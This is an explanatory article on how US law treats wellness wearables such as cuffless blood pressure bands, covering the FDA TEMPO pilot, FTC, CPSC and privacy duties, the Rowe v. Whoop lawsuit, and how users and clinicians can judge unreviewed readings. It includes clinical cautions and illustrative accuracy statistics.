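The FDA is already testing another middle route, called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). It lets selected companies offer a device for a medical purpose before the agency has authorized that use. Unlike the wellness policy, TEMPO is only for devices with a medical purpose.

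The pilot works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare program that makes recurring payments to health providers for managing chronic conditions. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page, participating companies must be based in the US, and their devices must not pose a potential for serious risk. Patients use the device under a clinician's supervision. Eligible conditions include hypertension, prediabetes, diabetes, chronic musculoskeletal pain and depression.

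The FDA may agree not to enforce its premarket authorization requirements and sometimes its rules on research with human subjects. In return, the company collects data on patient outcomes and reports problems. The FDA expects the company to apply for ordinary authorization later. The arrangement covers only patients in ACCESS, so a company can't use it to sell a blood pressure band to the general public.

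The FDA began accepting applications for its TEMPO pilot on 2 January 2026 and plans to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas. It announced the first participant on 22 July. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) lists only the Dexcom Glucose Health Program. The program is intended in part to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, a claim that would disqualify a product from general wellness status.

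The case for TEMPO is that patients get useful technology sooner and the FDA learns how it performs in ordinary care. Abe Sutton, who runs Medicare's innovation center, also pointed out in an FDA announcement (2026) that ACCESS pays for measurable improvements in health rather than individual services. A company whose device doesn't help patients should therefore find it harder to attract customers.

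The main objection is that patients receive a device before anyone has shown that it works for them. The FDA acknowledges that it has not yet evaluated whether Dexcom's program is effective for its uses in the pilot. The data may not show whether the program works either, because the FDA does not require a comparison group. If patients' blood sugar falls, the cause could be the program, a new medicine or extra attention from a clinician.

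ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence an applicant needs, and that nobody knows how quickly health providers in ACCESS will adopt the devices. For a company that already has a good study of a hypertension alert, an ordinary 510(k) is probably the better choice, because anyone covered by the indications can then buy the product.

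## Legal duties that apply without FDA review

The wellness policy covers only the FDA's device rules. A company that relies on it still has legal duties to other agencies, the states and its customers. Some of these duties depend on whether the wearable is legally a medical device, which the FDA deliberately leaves undecided.

| Who can act | What they enforce | Does it matter whether the wearable is a device? |
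|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Evidence for advertising claims; notice of health data breaches | No |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Reports of dangerous products | Yes. The duty to report generally applies only to products that are not devices. |
| State attorneys general and, in some states, consumers | Health privacy laws | Usually not |
| Buyers who sue | Laws against false advertising and unlawful sales | Only if they argue that the sale itself was illegal |
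| FDA | Device law | Yes |

### Evidence for advertising claims

The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. A company must have support for a factual claim before publishing it, and for health claims the FTC expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence". That means objective tests by qualified people, using methods that experts in the field accept.

The FTC's standard covers more than the FDA's validation condition, which applies only to values that look clinical. The FTC considers everything a reasonable buyer would take from an advertisement, including what it implies. "See how your training changes your blood pressure" implies that a band can detect changes. A seated test on the day of calibration is poor evidence for that, even if the FDA would accept it as validation of the blood pressure reading.

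The FTC has applied the standard to a cuffless blood pressure product. In December 2016 it settled with Aura Labs, which sold a phone app called Instant Blood Pressure for about $5. The user put a finger over the camera and held the phone to the chest. Aura advertised that the app was as accurate as a cuff, and the FTC alleged that its readings were much less accurate. The settlement barred Aura from making such claims without proper evidence and included a judgment of about $596,000, which the FTC suspended because Aura couldn't pay.

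The FTC would find it harder to get that money today because the Supreme Court, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), ended the agency's usual way of recovering buyers' losses in court. A company that makes a misleading claim for the first time may therefore face only an order to stop, with penalties if it breaks the order.

### The Health Breach Notification Rule

The FTC can seek civil penalties for a first violation of its Health Breach Notification Rule. The rule covers companies outside federal health privacy law that offer a "personal health record", an electronic record that can draw health information from several sources and is mainly for the individual. An app that combines a wearable band's readings with imported medical records would probably qualify as one.

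Under this rule, a breach includes a company's own disclosure of health data without the user's permission, as well as a hack. The company must notify affected users within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the company must notify the FTC at the same time. If at least 500 of them live in one state, it must also notify the media.

In May 2023, the developer of Premom, an ovulation tracking app, agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty under the rule. The FTC alleged that the app had shared users' health data with Google and a marketing company without permission, and that the developer had not notified users.

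### Injuries and the CPSC

The CPSC handles dangerous consumer products, but its main statute generally excludes medical devices. In the first footnote of the 2026 guidance, the FDA notes this exclusion and says it may consult the CPSC on which agency has authority over a product. The FDA adds that both agencies may have authority over some devices under other laws.

The exclusion of devices from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's jurisdiction depends on the legal definition of a device, so it still applies when the FDA decides not to enforce its rules for a product that meets that definition.

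If a wearable is not a device, its maker must tell the CPSC about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or about an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The company must report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports the conclusion that such a defect or risk exists. If the facts are unclear, it can usually take up to ten working days to investigate. A mild rash from a strap might not need a report, but a battery that burns someone's wrist very likely would.

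Fitbit recalled its Ionic smartwatch in 2022 after dozens of wearers reported burns from overheating batteries. In January 2025 the company agreed to pay $12.25 million to settle the CPSC's charge that it had not reported the hazard immediately.

A blood pressure band may fall into a gap between the CPSC's and the FDA's reporting rules. If the band is a device, the duty to report to the CPSC generally doesn't apply, and the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its own injury-reporting rule for low-risk wellness products. But a maker that relied on this gap would have to argue that it had been selling a medical device without clearance, so reporting a serious burn to the CPSC is safer.

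A maker's duty is less clear if someone skips treatment because of a falsely low reading. The CPSC mostly deals with physical hazards such as fire and choking, so a misleading reading would be an unusual case for it.

### Privacy

The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, most health providers and the contractors that handle data for them. A company that sells bands directly to the public is usually none of these. If a user sends blood pressure estimates to a doctor, HIPAA protects the doctor's copy but not the company's. When users import their medical records into a wellness app, HIPAA generally does not protect the app's copy.

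HIPAA can apply to part of a wearable company's business, for example when the company runs a program on behalf of an insurer. This may become more common. SGI Europe reports that Oura sees its long-term opportunity in care pathways, employer benefits and links with health plans.

State law fills some of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies on 31 March 2024, expressly covers vital signs, bodily measurements, and health information that a company infers from other data. It applies to companies of any size. A company needs consent to collect or share more health data than it needs to provide the product the user asked for. Selling health data requires a signed authorization, which expires after a year. Users can ask which third parties received their data and can have it deleted.

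Washington's attorney general and consumers can both enforce the act, but a consumer who sues must show an injury to "business or property". That may be difficult for someone whose only complaint is that an advertiser learned their resting heart rate.

Plaintiffs elsewhere have sued under older laws. In August 2025, Steven Lomeli sued Whoop in California, accusing the company of disclosing personal data to a third party through tracking software without users' consent (*Whoop Facing Class Action Lawsuit for Allegedly Sharing Users' Fitness Tracker Data*). Milberg's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) relies on California's medical confidentiality law and a federal law on video viewing records, which provides for damages of at least $2,500 a person.

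Private lawsuits over privacy can cost far more than an FTC penalty. In October 2026, a judge said he would approve a $59.5 million settlement over a menstrual tracking app that shared health data with Google, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. The settlement is nearly 600 times the Premom penalty.

### Rowe v. Whoop

Wendell Rowe, a Californian who bought a Whoop MG band at a Best Buy store in 2025, sued Whoop in federal court in San Francisco on 18 November 2025. He wants to represent everyone in California who bought the band for personal use. KamberLaw's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) uses the FDA's warning letter about Blood Pressure Insights to make two arguments.

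The first argument is that the sale was illegal. California's Sherman Law adopts federal standards and bans the sale of "adulterated" or "misbranded" devices. The FDA had made both charges against the feature. Rowe's lawyers conclude that the product was "legally worthless" and that every buyer therefore lost money when they bought it, whether or not the readings were accurate.

The second allegation is that Whoop's advertising misled buyers. Rowe says he chose the $359 Life membership, which costs $120 a year more than the next tier down, only because Whoop promised "medical-grade" blood pressure readings. He is suing under three California consumer protection laws and for unjust enrichment, and wants money back and a court order against the conduct.

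The case seems to have barely advanced. In June 2026, ClassAction.org's summary, *Whoop Lawsuit Claims Blood Pressure Monitors Are Falsely Advertised as ‘Medical-Grade’*, showed no step after the filing, and no ruling appears to have been reported since. Readers can check the current status under docket number 3:25-cv-09910.

#### Whether the sale was illegal

The FDA's two 2026 documents don't defeat this argument outright. Rowe bought the band before the guidance existed, and the FDA's closeout letter covers only the modified feature. The agency's promise not to enforce federal law doesn't make a past sale lawful or bind California.

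But the guidance makes the warning letter less persuasive. The letter was the agency's opinion, not a court ruling, and the FDA has since abandoned its main argument, that a blood pressure estimate is inherently diagnostic. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Rowe may therefore have to prove that the feature was a device instead of just quoting the FDA.

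In the complaint, Rowe's lawyers also overstate the FDA's letter by writing that the agency found the Whoop MG band misbranded. The FDA made that finding only about Blood Pressure Insights. The band also tracks sleep and exercise and has a cleared electrocardiogram feature, so it's hard to see how the whole purchase was worthless.

For every 100,000 buyers, an award refunding the full $359 would cost Whoop $35.9 million, while one refunding the $120 premium would cost $12 million. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because the Life membership also includes the electrocardiogram.

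Whoop can also argue that only the federal government may enforce federal device law, and that Rowe is trying to enforce it through a state statute. That defense is weaker in California than it might be elsewhere, because in *Davidson v. Sprout Foods* (2024) the federal appeals court that covers the state let consumers sue under the Sherman Law over food labels that allegedly broke federal rules. A court could treat devices differently, but it would have to explain why.

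A defendant could also argue that the court should wait for the FDA. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that another federal appeals court reinstated a consumer class action in January 2024 because the delay would probably outweigh the benefit of the agency's expertise. Whoop would have even less reason to ask for a delay, since the FDA has already closed its case.

#### Whether the advertising misled buyers

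The advertising claim doesn't depend on whether the feature is a device, so the guidance and the closeout letter affect it much less. Whoop can't cite the closeout letter as proof of accuracy, and the guidance's ban on "medical grade" claims won't help the company. Its onboarding disclaimers may not help much either, because a customer at Best Buy sees them only after paying.

Rowe still has to prove that the claim was misleading, and his complaint has little evidence about the accuracy of the readings. It does not compare them with a cuff's, and it relies on the warning letter, in which the FDA did not allege that Whoop's estimates were wrong. The packaging Rowe saw used "medical-grade" for a "Heart Screener with ECG", a feature the FDA had cleared. His better evidence is Whoop's website, which listed the blood pressure feature among its "medical-grade" insights.

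Law360's *2nd Circ. Revives Decongestant 'Maximum Strength' Claims* reports that an appeals court recently revived claims over advertising that used the words "maximum strength" but found that federal regulation blocked most of the others, which were closer to what it covers. The rules for nonprescription drugs are different, so the case is only a rough guide to Rowe's chances.

Based on Rowe's suit, the law firm ArentFox Schiff advised companies with blood pressure features to assume that they are making a medical device. That advice doesn't reflect the 2026 guidance and is now too cautious for a feature like the one in Example 7. The firm's warning that FDA enforcement will lead to private lawsuits still holds.

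### Suits that need no FDA violation

A company can be sued over a feature that the FDA has never questioned. Sleep tracking is one of the safest wellness functions under the policy, but on 20 August 2026 the Clarkson Law Firm filed a proposed class action over Oura's marketing of it, according to Evertiq's *Oura faces lawsuit over sleep tracking accuracy claims* (2026). Popa (2026) reports in *Oura sued over its 95% sleep accuracy claim* that the suit challenges a claim of 95% accuracy and describes the ring's sleep stages as AI guesses. Oura's filing for its planned share offering lists litigation over its accuracy claims as a risk.

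Ordinary subscription law applies too. *WHOOP agrees $11m member payback* (the5krunner, 2026) reports that Whoop agreed in October to pay $11 million to settle a suit over automatic renewals in California. The settlement is about 39% of the full refunds the plaintiff wanted. A state court still has to approve it, and no court has ruled that Whoop broke the law.

### What the FDA can still do

The FDA keeps all its powers over a wearable that is a device, including the seizure, injunctions and fines it threatened Whoop with. It can also order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. It can warn the public about a product without first proving a violation, as it did with glucose watches in 2024.

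The FDA is most likely to use these powers against a product that doesn't meet the policy's conditions, such as one whose maker has no validation data. It could also act against a product that does meet them, but its regulations allow staff to depart from guidance only with "appropriate justification" and a supervisor's agreement. A company that had followed the guidance could also argue that it had no fair warning, though that might not stop the FDA from requiring changes in the future.

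The government has to go to court to seize a product or get an injunction, and the judge would decide independently whether the product is a device. The judge could reject the FDA's view, or could find that a product the FDA had tolerated for years had always been a device.

People who want the FDA to be stricter have less recourse. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A patient group that thinks a blood pressure band is dangerous can petition the FDA, but it probably can't make the agency act.

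The FDA may also be slow to learn of a problem. Without mandatory injury reports, it will depend mostly on complaints from users and doctors, and on what companies choose to tell it.

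## How users and clinicians should read an unreviewed measurement

When the FDA hasn't reviewed a feature, the wearer and the wearer's doctor have to judge its readings themselves. Medical societies have given them the most advice about blood pressure, and it is stricter than most product pages suggest. The European Society of Cardiology does not recommend using cuffless blood pressure devices for clinical decisions, because the evidence of their accuracy is insufficient (*Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices*, Ochoa, Abreu and colleagues, May 2026). The American Heart Association calls the devices' accuracy and clinical usefulness uncertain in a similar statement, summarized in *Top Things to Know* (Cohen and Brady, 2025).

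Neither society tells people to stop wearing the devices. A reading can be a good reason to take a proper measurement, but it can't replace one.

### Check whether the FDA has cleared the feature

The FDA advises people to search its 510(k) database by device name. Authorized blood pressure devices generally have the product code DXN. Users should check for the specific feature, because a watch with a cleared electrocardiogram may also have an uncleared blood pressure function. If the feature isn't listed, the FDA has probably not evaluated it, though since January 2026 a missing listing no longer means the seller is breaking the agency's rules.

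Clearance is also weaker evidence than many buyers think. Aktiia's clearance summary reports that its wristband met the ISO accuracy standard, but the clearance covers only adults aged 22 to 59 who calibrate the band every day. It therefore provides little evidence of the band's accuracy for a 65-year-old. Jordana Cohen, a hypertension researcher who chaired the group that wrote the American Heart Association's statement, overstated this limitation when she told the American Medical Association (AMA) that clearance "makes no representation of the accuracy of the device" (Smith, *Why your patients should think twice on cuffless BP devices*).

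### Find out how the maker tested it

A buyer should check what the maker compared the readings with, how long after calibration it tested the device, whom it tested, and what those people were doing. Cohen and Brady write that most validation happens immediately after calibration, in people who are sitting still. They add that accuracy may vary with skin tone, age, body shape and health. Pregnant women and people with atrial fibrillation should be especially careful, because makers have generally not validated wearables for them.

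A user can't answer any of the four questions from the claim "tested on thousands of users." If the maker publishes nothing more, the user should treat the measurement's accuracy as unknown.

Independent experts also review devices for the US Blood Pressure Validated Device Listing. One of them, Cohen, told the AMA that the group would add cuffless devices when they are ready.

### Confirm with a validated cuff or a laboratory test

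Cardiologists at Columbia University advise people who get a hypertension alert to confirm it with a home cuff and then see a doctor (Columbia Cardiology, *Feeling the Pressure*). The cuff needs checking too, because 81% of the 100 best-selling blood pressure devices on Amazon had not been adequately validated, according to a study Cohen cites. If the user also calibrates the band with a cuff that reads 8 mmHg too low, the band probably will too, and the matching readings will seem correct.

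People whose wearables show normal blood pressure still need regular blood pressure checks. According to the University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension*, guidelines call for a check every year after 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors.

For glucose or hemoglobin, the equivalent check is a laboratory blood test. The FDA tells anyone whose care depends on accurate glucose readings to ask a health professional about an authorized device.

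Symptoms matter more than any reading. In Berg's *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables*, the internist Aliasgar Chittalia says people should seek care right away if an alert keeps recurring or comes with chest pain, shortness of breath, dizziness or fainting. Someone with those symptoms should seek care right away even if the watch shows nothing unusual.

### Do not change medicines because of a wearable

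Jonathan Martin, a psychiatrist interviewed for the same AMA article, says that doctors and patients shouldn't use wearables "to make a diagnosis or to drive treatment". Two studies of the same optical wristband, described in *Wearable devices in the management of hypertension* (Eltayeb, Ahmed and Gupta, 2026), show why this caution applies to blood pressure. In the first, the wristband's average systolic error was only 0.46 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 7.75. In the second, it failed to track changes caused by medication and was systematically wrong at night.

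If a new tablet lowers someone's systolic pressure from 150 to 132 but their band still shows about 150, they might take a second tablet and faint. Another person might stop taking their tablets and still see the same reassuring reading for weeks.

Clinicians face the same problem when patients bring in their data. *Waking up to wearables* (McDonagh, Cross and colleagues, 2026) suggests that general practitioners could accept blood pressure data only from validated devices with a CE mark, and only for patients in groups the devices suit. American doctors could adopt a similar rule based on the validated device listing. This rule would help when a patient has a high reading in the clinic and a week of normal ones from a wristband. The doctor needs readings from a validated home cuff or a 24-hour cuff monitor to find out whether this is white coat hypertension.

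Patients should also ask whether anyone looks at the data they send. Chittalia warns that data in a patient portal may not be monitored in real time.

### Why a falsely normal reading can do more harm

Jessilyn Dunn, a biomedical engineer at Duke University, says that people often recheck abnormal wearable readings with an FDA-cleared device but may accept normal ones without another test (Martinez, 2026, *When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?*).

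Someone whose true systolic pressure is 136 mmHg is above the diagnostic threshold of 130. If their band has no bias and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the most that the ISO standard allows, it will still show a number below 130 about 23% of the time. Such a reading is more than 6 mmHg, or 0.75 standard deviations, too low.

The table shows the chance of a reading below 130 mmHg for other people. It also shows the chance for a band that reads 5 mmHg too low on average, which is the largest bias the first ISO criterion allows.

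| True systolic pressure (mmHg) | Unbiased band | Band that reads 5 mmHg low on average |
|---|---|---|
| 132 | 40% | 65% |
| 136 | 23% | 45% |
| 140 | 11% | 27% |
| 150 | Under 1% | 3% |

Random error therefore hides mainly mild hypertension. A band that relies too heavily on an old calibration is more dangerous, because it can also hide a large rise in blood pressure.

In this example, someone with a true pressure of 124 has the same 23% chance of a falsely high reading of 130 or more. But that person has a reason to check with a cuff, which will probably correct the mistake, while a falsely low reading gives the person at 136 no reason to check. Taking more readings helps only if the band's errors differ from night to night.

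Dunn calls the evidence for this behavior anecdotal, and no study appears to have measured how often people accept a normal wearable reading. Doctors have raised the same concern about Apple's hypertension notification, even though the FDA cleared it. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (2026), a person aged 60 or older who gets no alert still has a 34% chance of having hypertension.

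False alarms can be harmful too. Martin says that an irregular rhythm alert can worry a patient with atrial fibrillation, and that the worry raises the heart rate and may prolong the episode. A false blood pressure alarm takes up appointments, though a few good cuff readings will usually show that it was false.

### What the critics want

In his JAMA article, John Whyte of the AMA asks the FDA to consider what a wellness product does in practice as well as what its maker claims. He does not ask the agency to review every such product as a medical device, which he thinks could stifle innovation. Under his proposal, products that produce "individualized physiological insights" or influence decisions about seeking care would have to meet higher standards of validation and transparency (Craven). Those standards would apply to most of the blood pressure features now on sale, however they are advertised.

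Whyte compares wellness technology with dietary supplements. Since 1994, US law has let supplement makers advertise benefits such as better memory without the clinical evidence that drugs need. Their labels carry disclaimers, but studies suggest that consumers still assume the products have had some validation (Henry, *It's time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*). A blood pressure reading is easier to check than the effect of a memory pill, because a wearer can test it against a cuff in minutes, but the comparison still supports Whyte's doubt that a disclaimer is enough.

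He therefore proposes labels that state the main kind of evidence behind a product: consumer experience, observational data, performance validation studies or clinical trials. He also wants closer monitoring of widely used products after launch.

Sullivan and colleagues in Dunn's group at Duke object that the guidance does not define "validated". They warn of a "two-tier digital health ecosystem" in which some consumers get medical-looking information without the usual protections. They recommend minimum validation standards and a clear statement on each product that the FDA has not evaluated its measurements.

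The validation standard would probably do more good than disclaimers. According to the FDA, some users monitored their hypertension with Whoop's blood pressure feature despite its disclaimers.

Dunn overstates the change when she says that makers of devices with "clinically relevant parameters" previously had to demonstrate validity to the FDA. The agency took that position on blood pressure, but it had already tolerated wellness oximeters.

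Gregory Curfman, JAMA's executive editor, is more comfortable with the current system. He says the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission together provide a "meaningful but limited framework". He thinks more regulation may be necessary as products, particularly those that use AI, become more complex, and he expects future rules to focus on the boundary between wellness and diagnosis. But he would reserve strict rules for cases where the public clearly needs them.

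Curfman points out that low-risk wellness software is not legally a device, but this matters less for a blood pressure band, which relies on enforcement discretion. The FDA could therefore demand better validation by revising its guidance, without waiting for Congress.

In *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (Pratt, 2026), Jorge Nieva, a doctor, says the government doesn't need to regulate fitness trackers or apps for relaxation and sleep. Whyte would probably agree about those products, so the disagreement is over features whose numbers look like clinical measurements.

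### Whether wearables reach people who don't measure

The best argument for these features is that many people with hypertension get no measurement. *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring* cites a screening program of 1.5 million adults, 32% of whom had never had their blood pressure measured. About a third of the adults had hypertension, and roughly 41% of those didn't know it. In the US, only 22.5% of people with high blood pressure have it under control, according to *Wearable Technology in Cardiology*.

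Many of these people may already wear a suitable sensor. MedTech Dive reports an estimate that nearly half of Americans own a smartwatch or smart ring. An upward blood pressure trend on a watch could prompt someone to buy a cuff or book their first checkup in years. Adam Bress, one of the researchers who studied Apple's notification, says it would be "a good thing" if the feature got people into care and they had their blood pressure measured with a cuff.

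Whether a band does more good than harm depends largely on who wears it. Suppose 1,000 people with a true systolic pressure of 136 each see one reading from the unbiased band. Suppose also that one in five of those who see a high number follows up with a cuff, and one in five of those who see a normal number skips a checkup they would otherwise have had.

- If half the wearers would not otherwise have measured their blood pressure, the band leads to about 77 new diagnoses and delays about 23.
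- If only a tenth would not have, it leads to about 15 and delays about 41.

The one-in-five rates are invented, and real rates could differ between the two groups. If the rates are equal, the band has a net benefit only if more than about 23% of its wearers would not otherwise have taken a measurement.

McDonagh and colleagues write that early adopters of wearables are generally health-conscious and aware of their blood pressure, which makes the less favorable case more likely. Poorer groups have more hypertension and are less likely to own the devices. But hypertension is becoming more common among younger adults, who use wearables heavily, and a software update could add blood pressure estimates to trackers that people already own.

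### How patients and doctors act on readings

The largest recent survey, by the AMA (2026) and the medical news company Medscape, questioned 2,222 physicians in six countries between January and early March. Only 3% had never reviewed any of the types of wearable data in the survey. In the previous three months, 16% had patients booking visits at least once a week because of concerns about wearable data, and 21% were asked by patients at least once a week to review or discuss it. Physicians typically acted on such requests.

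In the survey, no more than 6% of physicians in any country had made wearable data part of their clinical workflow. Those who had were more confident interpreting the data and trusted its accuracy more. The survey can't show whether that trust was justified, because it did not compare readings with a reference or follow what happened to patients. It also leaves out people who saw a normal reading and never made an appointment.

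In interviews for *Integrating wearable mobile health technologies into chronic heart failure management*, most patients checked their watch data every day. Some looked at it particularly when they felt unwell, which is when a falsely normal reading could do the most damage. In interviews for *Patient Experiences of Digital Technology Use in Interstitial Lung Disease (PRODIGY-ILD Study)*, the data comforted some patients and worried others, and only some changed their behavior. Both studies involved people who were already ill, so healthy buyers of fitness bands may react differently.

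### Evidence of harm or benefit since January 2026

No published study appears to have shown that a blood pressure feature sold under the new policy has caused a missed diagnosis or an earlier one. The main US study of smartwatch alerts this year, published in JAMA in February, estimated how many people Apple's cleared feature would flag or miss, but did not track what users did next. Eltayeb and colleagues cite research suggesting that digital health tools can help patients take their medicines, but conclude that current evidence does not support using cuffless devices to guide treatment.

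The lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety, because the FDA isn't enforcing its injury-reporting rule for low-risk wellness products. Users and doctors can report problems through the agency's voluntary MedWatch form, but only if they notice them. Someone who has a stroke years after a series of falsely normal readings may never connect the two, so even mandatory reporting would miss many cases.

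A trial could measure harm and benefit together by giving bands to a random half of participants and checking everyone's blood pressure with a validated cuff a year later.
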